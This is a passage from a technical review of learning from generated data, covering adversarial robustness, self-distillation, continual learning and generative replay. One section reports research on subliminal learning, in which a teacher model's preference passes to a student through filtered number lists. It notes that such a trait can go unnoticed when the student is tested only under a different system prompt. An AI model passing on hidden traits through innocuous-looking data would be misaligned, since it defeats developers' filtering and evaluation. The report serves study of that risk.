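| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
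| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.4% | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The networks differ, so the data can't explain the whole gain. The second and third rows use the same architecture, and robust accuracy rose by about four points between them with 19 million more images, although the larger run also trained for longer. Clean accuracy rose too. With 50 million generated images, it was close to the 94.6% that Tao and colleagues obtained with ordinary training on a different network, so the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes had almost disappeared.

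These robust accuracy figures may be too high. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, and that developers can only measure robustness against known attacks. Huang and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and a stronger attack might fool the networks more often.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used up to 300 million generated images, or 6,000 for every real photograph in the training set. Their best network reached about 74% robust accuracy, up from the previous record of 71%.

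They also trained many networks of different sizes on images from seven versions of the generators, which ranged from poor to excellent. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. With their terms rearranged, it is

loss = A/N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + F)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of generated images. F measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, and is 0 for a perfect match. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last does not. A generator's flaws therefore set a limit that more of its images cannot overcome, much like the fixed error in strong model collapse. With the worst generator, extra computing power was best used mostly to enlarge the network.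 With one of the better generators, it was best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at similar rates.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with a perfect generator and unlimited computing power. Reaching human performance, which is also about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the study's best network needed. This forecast extrapolates a very long way and assumes that training methods stay the same.

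People do no better than 90% because some of the attacked images no longer look like their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small study with human participants that this was true of about 10% of them. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. A network that agreed with human judgement on such images would be marked wrong.

Generated images help even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, probably partly because a network that sees each image only once or a few times has little chance to memorise its label. Generated images may also help because they are easier to classify than real ones, as Huang and colleagues note from earlier work. They suggest that image quality may not be the main reason for the benefit. If hard images cause much of robust overfitting, a generator could raise average robust accuracy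 by producing fewer of these images from the tail of the distribution, but the average would not reveal any harm to rare cases.

The generator can also help without supplying any training images. In alignment, the classifier learns to make its internal representation of each picture similar to the generator's. Without generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy by more than two points. When Huang and colleagues instead aligned the classifier with another classifier trained on noisy pictures, robust accuracy was lower than without alignment. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what the generator learned by producing images.

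On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, adding 4 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another. However, the second network's accuracy under attacks with a limit on the total change fell from 53.3% to 50.8%.

These results do not conflict with the theory of model collapse. The generators learned directly from real photographs, and the researchers used the generated images to train only one generation of classifiers. Because no generator learned from another's images, errors could not build up as they do in a recursive loop.

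Training on generated images does not by itself make a network robust. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers trained only on generated images, without adversarial training, against adversarial perturbations with a very small budget of 1/255. The table compares these classifiers with similar ones trained on real photographs.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
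|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 20.5% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 5.1% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 6.3% |
| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 2.0% |

The networks trained on generated images were less accurate to begin with and lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack. A fourth network, which learned from 600 million generated images without labels, did better, keeping about 8% of its original accuracy. This was within the range of 2% to 22% for comparable networks trained on real photographs.

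Networks trained only on generated images were also less robust to common image flaws such as blur and sensor noise. Singh and colleagues attribute this to generated images being too clean, whereas real photographs already contain such flaws.

Mixing in real photographs removed the disadvantage of training on generated images. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP networks trained on sets of 371 million images that were all real, all generated or a mixture. Before any attack, accuracy was 55% with generated images alone and 66% with either of the other sets. Under a simpler, one-step attack, the network trained only on generated images kept 4% of its original accuracy, while the other two kept 12%.

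## Experiments: distillation from imperfect teachers

Experiments confirm that self-distillation can make a student more accurate than its teacher when the labels are noisy. Das and Sanghavi measured the difference on photo datasets with about 100 to 250 classes. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on the noisy labels.

### Noisy labels

Das and Sanghavi corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise replaced a label with any other label. Similar-class noise replaced it with a related one, such as "trout" for "shark". The third kind replaced it with one of the five classes that a teacher trained on clean labels was least able to distinguish from the correct one. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the student gained over its teacher when half the labels were corrupted. The weight on the teacher's predictions is ξ, so at ξ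 = 1 the student's training does not use the given labels.

| Dataset and noise | Network | Gain at ξ = 1 | Best ξ | Gain at best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random | ResNet-34 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| Caltech-256, random | VGG-16 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, similar class | ResNet-34 | 4.2 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, similar class | VGG-16 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Food-101, hardest classes | ResNet-34 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
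| Food-101, hardest classes | VGG-16 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

The best weight was above 1 in every row, as the theory of anti-learning predicts for heavy noise, though in one row going above 1 made little difference. A weight above 1 also worked best on two other datasets, Stanford Cars and Flowers-102, with 30% of the labels corrupted.

The gain depended on the labels being noisy. On Caltech-256 with random noise and ξ = 1, it was 8.5 points at 50% corruption, 6.1 at 30% and 2.5 at 10%. With clean labels, the student was slightly worse than its teacher on all three datasets in the table, by 0.04 to 0.37 points.

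Similar-class noise left the correct label more common than any wrong one, although the errors may look systematic. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five, so at 50% corruption half the shark images kept the label "shark", and each of the four other fish labels was given to only an eighth of them. Averaging labels over similar pictures therefore still favoured the correct one. None of these tests included a wrong label that was more common than the right one.

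Keeping most of the network fixed also made the task easier, because the noise could not affect the features. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, trained whole networks on noisy labels. The noise came from a privacy technique that changes some labels so that no one can be sure of any person's true label. After training a network, they retrained it on its own top predictions, either for every image or only for images where the prediction matched the given label.

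| Dataset | Given labels correct | Images where both labels agree | Agreeing labels correct | First network | Retrained on all | Retrained on agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 31% | 76.2% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 76% | 95.9% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4% | 11% | 76.1% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 56% | 94.8% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |

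The last three columns show accuracy on test images. Retraining on the agreeing labels worked best throughout, even when it used only 11% of the images. A random wrong label seldom matches a wrong prediction, so when the two agree, that is good evidence that both are right.

The network's agreement with a label is weaker evidence that the label is correct if the network has learned from the same mistakes. In the first row, the network's predictions were 59.3% correct on the training images. If its errors had been unrelated to the errors in the labels, and both had been spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 86% of the labels it agreed with would have been correct. Only 76% were, so the network and the labels shared more errors than chance would produce. A fully systematic error, such as a "wolf" label on every husky, would pass the check every time because the network would learn it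 too.

Retraining also left some of the damage from memorisation in place. On CIFAR-100 with 46% of the labels correct, the larger ResNet-34 overfitted the noise more than ResNet-18 and reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for the smaller network. Retraining on agreeing labels raised ResNet-34 to 43.9%, still just below ResNet-18 without retraining. When the first round of training also included a standard correction for noisy labels, retraining brought ResNet-34 to 46.5%.

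Das and colleagues used 5,000 correctly labelled images to decide when to stop training and to choose other settings, so these gains did not come from noisy labels alone. In their simulation with two well-separated classes, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7%. When they moved the classes close together and left the noise the same, retraining brought no improvement, because the first model could no longer correct many of the wrong labels.

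### Rare examples that look like mistakes

Keeping only the agreeing labels also discards correct labels on images that the first network misclassified, which probably included many unusual images. In the noisiest CIFAR-100 test, 22.4% of the images had a correct label, but only about 8.4% had a correct label and passed the check (76.1% of the 11% that agreed). The check therefore discarded more than 60% of the correct labels, compared with about 22% in the least noisy CIFAR-100 test.

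Averaging the labels of similar pictures carries the same risk. Suppose a network can barely tell apart 1,000 photographs, 980 of dogs and 20 of wolves, and 100 of the dogs are mislabelled "wolf". The labels are 90% accurate. A student that answers "dog" for every photograph is 98% accurate but gets every wolf wrong. If the pictures look alike, nothing in the data distinguishes a correctly labelled wolf from a mislabelled dog.

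Takanami and colleagues also explain why a student that learns only from its teacher's answers struggles when one class is rare. A linear classifier learns a direction that separates the classes and an offset that sets where the boundary falls along that direction. When the classes differ in size, the best penalty for learning the direction is not the best one for learning the offset. Holding the offset fixed during the early rounds of self-distillation reduced the problem.

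This evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare teacher and student on each group separately, as Sagawa and colleagues did with waterbirds and landbirds for another training method. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where all classes are the same size, can't answer the question.

### A language model that outperformed its teacher

Developers train many small language models by distillation from larger ones, but a teacher the same size as the student can also help. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied pre-training for a future in which computing power is plentiful and human text is scarce. They trained models, mostly with 300 million parameters, on only about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Repeating the text helped until the models began to overfit. The best ordinary model was trained on the text 16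 times and needed a penalty on large parameters 16 times the usual strength.

For self-distillation, they trained a teacher on the web text, used it to generate billions of tokens without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of the web text and the generated text. The table gives the loss on unseen web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Training text | Loss |
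|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | Real | 3.57 |
| Teacher | Real | 3.71 |
| Student | Generated | 4.07 |
| Student | Half real, half generated | 3.44 |
| Student of eight teachers | One tenth real, nine tenths generated | 3.36 |

The student in the fourth row gave the actual next token a probability about 14% higher, on geometric average, than the best ordinary model did. A mixture with three generated tokens for each real one did slightly better, at 3.43. The teacher in the table was not the best available, because its settings suited a member of an ensemble, but the best ordinary model was no better as a teacher.

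The real text was essential. The students in the third and fourth rows each trained on 6.7 billion tokens in total, but the one that saw only generated text ended up much worse than its teacher. Dang and colleagues likewise found that, in regression, a student trained only on a model's predictions can do substantially worse than that model.

These results are compatible with strong model collapse, in which generated data limits a model's performance once real data is abundant. With so little real text, overfitting was the larger problem, and the generated text reduced it. The students also used more computation. With the three-to-one mixture, a student processed 13.4 billion tokens, about four times as many as the best ordinary model, though that model would not have improved with more passes over the same text.

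The student gains from the teacher's text even though all of it derives from text that the student also had. Kim, Kotha and colleagues explain this gain as a hidden form of ensembling, drawing on a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. For example, either the topic of a passage or its grammar might be enough to predict many of its words. A single training run tends to rely on one of these clues, and another run with a different random start may rely on the other. The student might learn to use grammar from the real text and topic from the teacher's text, and so end up using both.

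Three separately trained 300-million-parameter models, averaged together, had a lower loss than predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Training ten models jointly lowered the loss by only 0.02 compared with one model, which suggests that the benefit comes from independent runs learning different things. A student distilled from an ensemble of eight models kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of its size.

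These results don't directly show that a student combines its teacher's clues with its own. The generated text may help simply by preventing overfitting. The students worked best with the usual strength of penalty on large parameters, a sixteenth of what the best ordinary model needed, so the generated text apparently replaced some of the penalty's effect.

### What sampled text leaves out

The students in that experiment were trained only on words sampled from their teacher's probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves. To see what this loses, suppose that after "At the vet's she was holding a", the teacher gives "dog" 70%, "cat" 29% and "ferret" 1%, while the student currently gives them 60%, 30% and 10%.

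With the standard loss, training pushes each word's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" 70% and the student gives it 60%. If the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities, the push on "dog" is 70 − 60 = +10. If the target is a single sampled word, that word counts as 100% and the others as zero.

| Target | Push on "dog" | Push on "cat" | Push on "ferret" |
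|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | +10 | −1 | −9 |
| "dog" (sampled 70% of the time) | +40 | −30 | −10 |
| "cat" (sampled 29% of the time) | −60 | +70 | −10 |
| "ferret" (sampled 1% of the time) | −60 | −30 | +90 |

The average of the last three rows, weighted by how often each word comes up, equals the first row. Sampling therefore adds random error but no consistent bias, and with enough text the student learns the same thing either way.

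When there isn't enough text, the student learns rare words worst. If "ferret" never appears in the samples, every sample lowers the student's score for it, however low it already is. Training on the teacher's probabilities lowers the score only until the student gives "ferret" the same 1% probability as the teacher.

A real model chooses among far more than three words. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3, whose models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. A student that sees the teacher's full probabilities receives about 150,000 numbers at every position in the text, instead of the single token it would get from sampled text. This can make learning much faster, but it passes on the teacher's faults just as efficiently.

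### A teacher that has seen the answer

Robert and Qader review a method called on-policy self-distillation, which uses the full probabilities to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. It has three steps:

1. The model, as student, writes its own solution to a problem.
2. A copy of the model, as teacher, reads the problem together with a reference solution. At each position in the student's text, it gives its probabilities for the next token.
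3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher has more information than the student but is no more capable. In the work that introduced the method, a small Qwen3 model's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 36.7% to 43.9% before falling to 41.1% by the end of training.

Other tests found that self-distillation did harm. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 40% in mathematical reasoning performance across four models, and attributes them to the student expressing less uncertainty. When the teacher had rich information about the solution, the student wrote shorter answers with fewer signs of doubt. It improved quickly on problems like those in training but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where it needed to identify a doubtful step and try another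 approach.

Robert and Qader distinguish this cause of narrowing from two others that don't require an informed teacher. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, tends to make common correct solutions more common and the rest rarer. Repeatedly training a model on its own output makes rare outputs rarer, as in model collapse. On-policy self-distillation can narrow a model's outputs in similar ways, but showing the teacher the solution adds a separate bias.

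The size of that bias at each token depends on how much seeing the solution changes the token's probability. Suppose the model would write "wait" with 5% probability at some point in a problem, but only 0.5% if it had read the solution. Training then discourages "wait", although pausing to check is useful to a model that doesn't know the answer. This happens in problem after problem, so more training data can't average it away.

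If this explanation is right, the damage should depend on what the teacher sees, and several studies in the review suggest that it does. Kaur and colleagues found that showing the teacher solutions lowered the accuracy of models trained for long reasoning by up to a relative 17%, but helped models trained simply to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues varied the information given to a stronger teacher training a weaker student. The student scored 63.0 on a general-knowledge test when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps without the calculations. Robert and Qader note that nobody has tested whether the token-level explanation can predict which information will do harm.

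Average accuracy can hide part of the loss. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, also in the review, self-distillation raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher saw a correct solution chosen at random from the student's own successes. If fifteen of sixteen successes use algebra and one uses geometry, the teacher will see algebra fifteen times out of sixteen, and the student will drift further towards it. Here distillation did raise an average while losing rare cases, though these were ways of solving a problem rather than groups of people or kinds of animal.

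The teacher in the web-text experiment had no information that the student lacked, which avoided the bias of an informed teacher. The successful students also kept training on real text. In on-policy self-distillation, by contrast, the reference solution reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

Robert and Qader caution that scores in this field are fragile. The competition tests have only thirty questions, so one answer changes a score by more than three points, and a different random seed alone can shift it by up to fifteen. Most of the studies used small models from a single family, and for Qwen models even random training signals have sometimes raised scores.

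### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit a teacher's bias from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student on the rest without showing it the instruction about the animal. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before training.

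In the most informative control Xie and Hu describe, the teacher and student came from different base models, and the preference did not pass from one to the other. A person reading the numbers could not have found a hidden message readable by any model, because the effect depended on how a particular model's parameters link numbers with animals. Cloud and colleagues also observed the effect with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

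The preference slightly but systematically changes which digits the teacher is more likely to produce. This matters for distillation because the same shift recurs throughout the data, while ordinary randomness cancels out. Schrodi and colleagues later traced the signal to the positions where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's. The effect disappeared when they left those positions out of training.

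Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on a small dataset, by training far fewer numbers than the model contains. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a correction to each table of weights, built by multiplying two much thinner tables. The width of the thin tables is the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

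Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists of numbers from each teacher, then asked them 50 questions, 100 times each. Before training, their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The best rank varied from animal to animal, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. They interpret this to mean that at certain ranks the student can match the teacher's numbers only by changing in a way that also affects its preferences among animals.

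The system prompt, a short standing instruction that models usually receive before the user's question, mattered as much. The 50.4% came from a student that had the same default prompt in training and testing. Without a prompt at test time, the figure was 12.9%. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. A developer who tested this student only with the Qwen prompt would have missed the trait.

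The follow-up by Nief and colleagues suggests that subliminal learning may not be a general hazard of distillation, at least in the open models they tested. They found it in Gemma 3 as well as Qwen, but not in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had also found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too.

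## Experiments: continual learning on streams that contain generated data

Replay, the usual remedy for forgetting, stores old examples in a replay buffer and mixes them into later training. In theory, a developer who keeps all the real data can stop the error from growing without limit. But web images and text rarely come with a record of their origin, so the buffer can fill up with generated data. Researchers have tested replay on streams contaminated in this way, and have also tested generative replay, in which a model produces the old examples on purpose.

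### Image streams with generated substitutes

*Dealing with Synthetic Data Contamination in Online Continual Learning* (Wang, Michel and colleagues, 2024) studies a demanding form of continual learning. New classes arrive in groups, the network sees each new image only once unless the buffer stores it, and it must recognise all classes together at the end.

They used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make a generated version of each dataset, with prompts such as "an image of a helicopter". They then contaminated the stream by replacing a share of the real photographs with generated ones. The labels stayed correct, and the test photographs were all real.

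With plain replay, which stores a random selection of images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 38.7% on the clean stream to 25.6% at a contamination ratio of 95%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 25.1% to 3.9%. Five other, more elaborate replay methods also lost accuracy on every dataset, and lost more as the generated share rose.

Contamination made the network learn new classes less well and forget more. On ImageNet-100, plain replay's accuracy on classes it had just learned fell from 53.9% on clean data to 35.3% at 95% contamination. The share of that accuracy it later lost rose from 39.4% to 47.8%.

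Using several generators helped a little on CIFAR-100 but not on TinyImageNet. When five generators each supplied a fifth of the substitutes, plain replay reached 28.4% on CIFAR-100 at 95% contamination, about three points more than with Stable Diffusion XL alone.

### What the buffer contains

Wang and colleagues controlled what went into the buffer to find out how much it matters. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, where plain replay scored 38.7% on clean data.

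| Images in the buffer | 70% of stream generated | 80% of stream generated |
|---|---|---|
| Only real | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Random selection | 32.8% | 31.3% |
| Only generated | 22.5% | 22.0% |

Replay with only real images in the buffer almost fully offset the harm from a stream that was 80% generated images. But for this test, Wang and colleagues identified the real images for the program. A developer who collects images from the web would not usually know which ones are real.

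The buffer matters so much because it supplies most of the training images. Each training step used 10 new images and 64 from the buffer. At 80% contamination, about 8 of the 10 new images are generated. If the buffer holds only real images, those 8 make up 11% of the 74 images in the step. The generated share is about 80% with a buffer filled at random and 97% with a buffer of only generated images. Training may also reuse a stored image in dozens of steps, whereas it uses an image that is not stored only once.

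Swapping images removes real photographs as well as adding generated ones, so the test alone can't separate the two effects. At 80% contamination, only 10,000 of the 50,000 real photographs in CIFAR-100 remained. But the real-only buffer nearly matched the clean result with those same 10,000, so a shortage of real images can explain little of the loss at that level.

At 95% contamination, the loss of real photographs may explain much more of the harm. Only 25 per class remain in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, too few to fill the buffer for either dataset. Training on those photographs alone would show how much harm the generated images add. On the web, generated images are mostly added to the real ones instead of replacing them, so a collection could be 95% generated and still contain every real photograph.

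### Storing the images that the network finds uncertain

Since developers seldom know which images are real, Wang and colleagues looked for an indirect sign. They found that networks tend to be more certain about generated images, which vary less than real ones. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the network's probability for class c. A prediction of 99% dog and 1% cat has an entropy of 0.06, while one of 60% dog and 40% cat has an entropy of 0.67.

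Their method, ESRM, uses entropy to decide which images to store:

1. Compute the entropy of every image in the new batch, and rule out the half with the lowest entropy.
2. Store all the remaining images until the buffer is full. After that, store each one with a probability that falls as the stream goes on, so that later images don't crowd out earlier ones.
3. To make room for a new image, pick a stored image at random, look up its class, and delete the image of that class with the lowest entropy.
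4. After each group of classes, recompute the entropy of all the stored images with the current network.

The generated share of the buffer started close to that of the stream and fell as training went on.

ESRM also changes the network's representations, the lists of numbers that it computes from images before choosing a class. Generated images of one class form a tight cluster, while real ones are more scattered. A network can therefore learn to classify generated images well and still do badly on real ones. ESRM splits each new batch into a high-entropy half, which is more likely to be real, and a low-entropy half, which is more likely to be generated. It then pulls images of the same class in the two halves together. The loss for matching group A to group B is

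Σ_(i in A) average over p of [ −log( exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_(d in B) exp(z_i · z_d / τ) ) ]

Here z_i is the representation of image i, p runs over the images in B with the same label as i, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when an image is more similar to the images of its own class in the other group than to the rest of that group. ESRM applies this loss in both directions, and also between new and stored images.

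The last component is a form of self-distillation. The network learns to match its prediction for an image to its prediction for a randomly altered copy, which reduces overconfidence. Unlike in the earlier forms of self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same network at the same point in training.

| Generated share | CIFAR-100, plain replay | CIFAR-100, ESRM | TinyImageNet, plain replay | TinyImageNet, ESRM | ImageNet-100, plain replay | ImageNet-100, ESRM |
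|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.7% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 32.2% | 33.4% | 39.7% |
| 50% | 36.4% | 46.6% | 18.0% | 29.4% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| 80% | 31.3% | 44.5% | 11.3% | 25.7% | 23.6% | 39.5% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 3.9% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 32.9% |

ESRM's accuracy barely fell on ImageNet-100 up to 80% contamination. On TinyImageNet at 95%, it fell 19 points, nearly as much as with plain replay, although ESRM started higher. On CIFAR-10, the rival method OnPro was more accurate up to 70% contamination, and ESRM led only from 80%.

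Choosing images by entropy accounts for a modest part of ESRM's advantage. On CIFAR-100 at 80% contamination, the full method scored 44.5%. With everything else unchanged, it scored 42.6% with a random buffer and 46.9% with a buffer of only real images. Entropy therefore provided a little under half of the gain possible from perfect selection. Even with a random buffer, ESRM was 11 points ahead of plain replay, so most of its lead came from other parts of its training. Removing the matching loss lowered the score by 2.2 points, and removing self-distillation lowered it by 1.9.

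### How well certainty reveals an image's origin

Entropy is only a weak sign of whether an image is real or generated. After ESRM had trained on a half-generated version of ImageNet-100, a randomly chosen real image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen generated one about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Blur, among other things, can also cause high entropy. Still, selecting images with high entropy should tend to keep unusual real photographs, whereas the label-agreement check in self-distillation tends to discard them.

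Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only five generators and very simple prompts. If newer generators made images as varied as real photographs, the difference in certainty could disappear. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on this in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They generated images of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, trained classifiers only on those images, and tested them on real photographs.

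When the prompt was just the name of the class, newer generators produced worse training data. Their images looked better but had narrowed to a polished, typical style. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised these images with increasing ease, so with simple prompts the difference in certainty may even grow with newer generators.

Detailed captions made the images more varied and partly reduced this effect, so they would probably weaken the signal. The prompts people use in practice may therefore matter more than the age of the generator. Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not test continual learning, so applying their results to ESRM is an inference.

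They also found that fine texture stayed unrealistic even with detailed captions, so a detector might use texture instead of certainty. A network's representations can show whether an image is real or generated much more clearly than its certainty can. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, examined a classifier that had learned CIFAR-100 with generative replay. A linear model, given only the classifier's representations, distinguished real images from generated ones with at least 99.9% accuracy. But the linear model had learned from labelled examples of both kinds, and all the generated ones came from the system under study, whereas generated images on the web come from many generators, including new ones.

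A detector therefore needs updating, and it can forget what it learned earlier. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026), training a detector on images from recent generators, with replay, raised its accuracy on such images by about 19 points but lowered it by nearly 4 points on Chameleon, a collection of images found in circulation. Adding other images collected from the internet, without replay, lowered accuracy on Chameleon by 13 points. With a replay buffer of 3% of the old data, accuracy improved on all the collections of images found in circulation.

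### Generators that learn from their own output

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces rehearsal of old material to Robins in 1995 and generative replay to Shin and colleagues in 2017. In the usual form of generative replay, the generator trains on the same mixture of new real data and replayed data as the model that does the tasks. The first generator learns the first task from real data, and each later generator learns it from the previous generator's output. By the tenth task, the replayed examples of the first task have passed through nine generators.

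Lan, Taghia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G*, argue that the generator itself forgets, increasingly reproducing only the most common patterns in the data as tasks accumulate. They predicted delays in a mobile network, which depend heavily on the type of device. They kept several generators, each suited to particular device types, and report that this improved predictions for the tail of the delay distribution. Like methods that protect known groups, this approach requires knowing in advance which groups matter.

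Zverev and colleagues trained two kinds of image generator on Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then repeatedly retrained each one on a same-sized dataset produced by its previous version. This is an extreme case of replacing real data with generated data, because training used no real photographs after the first round.

To measure the drift, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a standard image network extracts from two sets of pictures:

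‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

The μ terms are the average features of the two sets, and the Σ terms describe how the features vary together. The distance rose over the rounds until the generated flowers were as far from the real ones as CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles are.

The labels became unreliable sooner. After each round, Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier on the generated pictures, labelled with the flower names the generator had been asked for, and tested it on real photographs. Within a few rounds, its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, about 1%. Another measure of the distance between datasets stayed stable for one family of generators, so a developer relying on it could have missed the decline.

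Zverev and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but the flower experiment supports this only for loops without any real data, where theory also predicts growing error. In generative replay, each new task still adds real data, so the result applies most directly to the oldest tasks, whose real examples are never used again.

### A robot that rehearses generated demonstrations

Over shorter sequences, generative replay can reduce forgetting considerably. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts both a robot's next actions and what its cameras will see afterwards. The robot first learned six tasks together from human demonstrations, then four more one at a time.

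Before each new task, the REGEN method generated ten demonstrations of every earlier task. It gave the model the old task's written instruction and a real camera view from the new task. The model predicted some actions and the resulting view, then continued from that view until it predicted that the task was complete. The robot then trained on these generated demonstrations and real ones of the new task.

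The table shows forgetting in three sets of simulated tasks, measured as the average share of a task's initial success rate that the robot lost as it learned later tasks. A negative value means a slight improvement.

| Method | Different objects | Different goals | Different layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.5% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
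| REGEN | 26.1% | 44.9% | 17.6% |
| Replay from a simulator | 3.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Replay of human demonstrations | 4.8% | 7.2% | −0.3% |

REGEN more than halved forgetting in all three task sets, but was much less effective than replaying real demonstrations. It also had some advantage on the tasks with different layouts, because generation started from object arrangements taken from the earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters, barely reduced forgetting. On a physical robot arm with three tasks, REGEN reduced forgetting from 96.3% to 60.5%.

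The generated views became less accurate with each new task, and the robot forgot more as their quality fell. The actions often didn't match the views either. At the first stage, 83% of the generated demonstrations appeared to end in success, but only 42% of the action sequences succeeded in the simulator, so at least 41% of the demonstrations looked successful but contained actions that failed.

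The demonstrations in simulator replay also came from the robot's own earlier models, but the simulator determined what happened after each action, and learning from them did little harm. Most of REGEN's remaining forgetting therefore seems to come from errors in the generated views and from actions that don't fit them.

### Generators that stay close to real images

A developer can avoid repeated copying by starting with a large pretrained generator and adapting it to real images from each task. *LoRA-Loop* (2025) describes this approach for models that connect images with text, and compares it with storing real images. Generated replay had a slightly lower final accuracy (85.9%) than storing two real images per class (86.9%) or eight (88.1%). It needed 31 megabytes of storage, while the stored images needed 119 and 328 megabytes respectively.

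*DR.WILSS* (2026) applies a similar idea to finding objects within images. It keeps the generator's settings fixed and uses small adapters to fit the generator's output to the training data. Generated images make up half of each batch. The system also checks whether each generated image contains the expected objects, but this check relies on the model's own predictions, so it may miss errors that the model and the generator share.

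### Language models that replay their own text

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models on new material while replaying text that the original model had written. They compared two losses for the replayed text. The first trains the model to predict the actual next word, as in ordinary training. The second, a form of distillation, trains it to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word.

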